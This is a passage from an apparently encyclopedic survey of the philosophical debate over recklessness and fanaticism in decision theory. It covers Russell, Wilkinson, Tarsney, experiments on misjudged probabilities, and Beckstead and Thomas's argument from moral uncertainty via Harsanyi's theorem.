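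Negative Reflection also causes problems in everyday choices. Suppose that neither a hike nor a show is better than the other, even if the hike comes with a free sticker. Compare two plans for a coin toss. The first gives the hike and a sticker on heads and the show on tails, while the second gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first is better, because it gives the same chances of a hike and a show, plus a chance of a sticker. But on heads, the hike with a sticker is no better than the show, and on tails, the show is no better than the hike, so Negative Reflection implies that the first plan is no better than the second.

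Russell also finds that a weaker set of principles points in the opposite direction. Background Independence, stochastic dominance and a sure-thing principle for finitely many cases, together with some technical assumptions, imply that we must be reckless about gains or about losses.

Suppose n lives have a utility of −2⁻ⁿ. This function satisfies Background Independence, because adding one life to every outcome halves every utility and so leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. Utility has a ceiling of zero but no floor, since each life lost doubles the disutility. An agent with this function would rather lose 100 lives for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of losing 120. With a gentler curve, the possible loss would have to be larger, but some loss would always be bad enough for the agent to make the same choice.

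Russell does not claim to know whether recklessness is correct. He thinks that every consistent view is very strange, and that reckless views are no longer more elegant than their rivals, because Separability and Negative Reflection fit more easily with theories that reject recklessness.

### Wilkinson's answer

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson concedes that an argument from Separability in its general form fails. He also rejects the version restricted to finitely many outcomes. A reasonable person can hardly rule out that Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game, and it would be absurd for that possibility to affect what we should do today.

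His replacement applies Separability only when the distant lottery is probabilistically independent of the options here, so that learning the result of one reveals nothing about the other. This blocks the contradiction Russell found, because the same coins determine all the lotteries in it. It also blocks the argument from A, B and C, because the distant lives in that argument exist in exactly the cases where C succeeds.

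But the argument from ancient Egypt still works. Given the uncertainty described above, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 2 million people is better than saving one person for certain. That uncertainty is independent of the rescue, so the new principle implies that the long shot is also better without it. With a wide enough spread of possible pasts, the same result holds for any smaller probability, so the argument still leads to recklessness.

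Wilkinson knows of no conflict between the new principle, stochastic dominance and recklessness. A short argument supports him, if we can measure value by adding up lives. We can rank lottery X above lottery Y whenever some independent background uncertainty would make X stochastically dominate Y. No other background could then make Y dominate X. Adding independent uncertainty to both lotteries never removes dominance, so combining two such backgrounds would make each lottery dominate the other, which is impossible.

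He still has to explain why we should accept this principle and not the general one, so he proposes a weakened sure-thing principle. Suppose we divide the possibilities into cases, and in every case we face the same two options, X and Y, with a constant added to all their outcomes. If X is better than Y in each case, then X is better overall. Learning how the Indus Valley turned out divides the possibilities in this way, but learning the result of one St Petersburg game does not, because the pair of options changes with the result. We compare an unplayed game with 2 units, or 4, or 8.

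This defence is weak because it proves too much. As Wilkinson notes, the new principle and stochastic dominance together imply almost every verdict of expected value theory, since a suitable background can make any lottery dominate another with a lower expected value. They therefore forbid saving 1,000 people for certain instead of taking an even chance of saving 2,001. Even someone who is only mildly cautious about saving lives has to reject one of these principles, and will probably reject the new one. The revised argument seems consistent, but it no longer offers much to people who wanted a case for recklessness that does not depend on expected value theory.

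### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney defends a view on which stochastic dominance is the only requirement on choices under risk. Russell points out that, on this view, if nothing else in the world is uncertain, saving one person for certain is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as taking a long shot, so an agent may choose either.

In practice, other things are always uncertain, so the view is more demanding than it sounds. As Wilkinson reports, Tarsney thinks that the value of distant events depends roughly on the number of inhabited planets. Cosmology and the Drake equation, a formula for estimating the number of civilisations, leave that number very uncertain. A reasonable person should also give some credence to even wider ranges of possibilities. Tarsney concludes that stochastic dominance often requires people to take long shots with probabilities as low as one in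 a billion, and probably much lower.

With the background in the ancient Egypt example, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 2 million people is better than saving one person for certain. But if the chance is one in 10 million, no prize is large enough to make the gamble dominate, so the agent may take it or refuse it. A wider background would lower the cutoff probability.

Tarsney's view fits common sense fairly well, because it requires people to take some small chances seriously but lets them refuse the most extreme gambles. The complaint about ancient history still applies, since what an agent must do depends on how uncertain she is about things she cannot affect. Russell also calls Tarsney's rejection of recklessness half-hearted, because the view still permits a person to give up a certain good for any chance, however tiny, of a vast prize.

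### Explaining the intuition away

The case for accepting recklessness is stronger if we can explain why it would seem wrong even if it were right. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that intuition may be unreliable when payoffs are arbitrarily large, citing Baron and Greene (1996) on how badly people evaluate options that affect large numbers of people. As with Pascal's mugging, worries about trickery or faulty evidence may add to our reluctance.

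Wilkinson emphasises mistakes about probability, and cites several experiments:

- Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018) asked jurors to judge a defendant mainly on fingerprint evidence. They were as likely to convict when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.
- Gurmankin and Baron (2005) asked people about a medical operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm. Many thought it no worse than an operation with no risk.
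- McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) offered insurance against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss, and found subjects who would not pay anything for it.

These results suggest that people often treat a small chance as no chance, or fail to distinguish one small chance from another. If so, someone who refuses a one-in-a-million chance of a vast prize may not be responding to how small the chance is. But the people in these experiments never had to choose between a certain good and a tiny chance of an enormous one. A person might make all three mistakes and still be right that no prize justifies letting someone die for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting it.

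The same explanation weakens the intuitions against timidity. Each of the devil's trades looks attractive partly because a fall from 0.999 to 0.998 seems negligible, which is the kind of mistake people make in the experiments. Nobody can picture the difference between 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰¹ years of life either. If we distrust our reaction to the last ticket, we should also distrust our reaction to the trades that lead there. This problem affects the arguments from distant events less, because we can believe that ancient history is irrelevant to a rescue today without imagining large numbers.

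Opponents of recklessness also have arguments that do not rely on intuitions about particular gambles. Smith argues that people have limited time and cannot calculate probabilities exactly, so any decision rule must allow a small margin of error. Since we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, Smith concludes that we may also ignore those with a probability close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore probabilities below some number, we may then ignore those below twice that number, then three times, and so on until we may ignore everything.

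Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over enough repetitions, but we live only once, and nobody lives long enough for an extreme long shot to be likely to succeed. Wilkinson thinks this argument has some force when people choose for their own benefit. In ethics, though, many people make decisions that affect the world, and if all of them maximise expected value, some of the long shots will eventually succeed.

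That reply requires an enormous number of decisions. If 10 billion people each took a million independent gambles, each with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 1 in 10⁸⁴. Wilkinson notes that the universe may contain infinitely many people making decisions, but this seems a weak reason for a donor on Earth to give up saving a life.

### Recklessness from moral uncertainty

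Beckstead and Thomas give an argument that even someone who thinks recklessness is almost certainly wrong should be reckless. Few people can be certain which theory of value is correct, and some philosophers think we should handle this uncertainty as we handle any other, by maximising expected utility. The argument makes three assumptions about lotteries with finitely many outcomes:

1. Each theory to which the person gives some credence ranks these lotteries by expected utility, using its own utility function.
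2. The person's own preferences also rank them by expected utility, using some further function u.
3. If all the theories rank A at least as high as B, she does not prefer B. If at least one of them also ranks A strictly higher, she prefers A.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that u is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, in which every weight is positive:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ.

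If one of these functions has no upper limit, neither does u, unless another theory cancels it out by counting the same goods as bad. The size of the weights does not matter, so the argument does not require a way to compare how much is at stake on different theories. A smaller weight only means that the payoff must be larger for the gamble to be worth taking.

Suppose a person gives a weight of 0.999999 to a bounded theory, on which saving n people has a utility of 10¹⁰ × n/(n + 10¹⁰), and a weight of one in a million to an unbounded theory, on which it has a utility of n. If she used the bounded theory alone, she would never give up saving 1,000 people for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any larger number. If she uses both theories, weighted this way, she prefers the gamble once the prize is more than about 10²¹ people.

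One could resist by giving reckless theories zero credence. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to justify, because many standard theories of value have no upper limit and all the alternatives have serious problems.

A more promising way out is to reject expected utility for handling moral uncertainty. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) defend "My Favourite Theory", the view that a person should follow the moral theory she thinks most likely to be true. Someone who is fairly confident in a timid theory can then act on it. But if a person has 34 percent credence in one theory and 33 percent in each of two others, she must follow the first even when what she does is wrong according to both of the others.

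Other philosophers, such as Brian Weatherson, deny that there are any interesting rules for how preferences should reflect moral uncertainty. On this view, a person should value what is actually good, whatever her doubts about which theory is correct. So if a timid theory is true, her slight credence in a reckless one gives her no reason to gamble.
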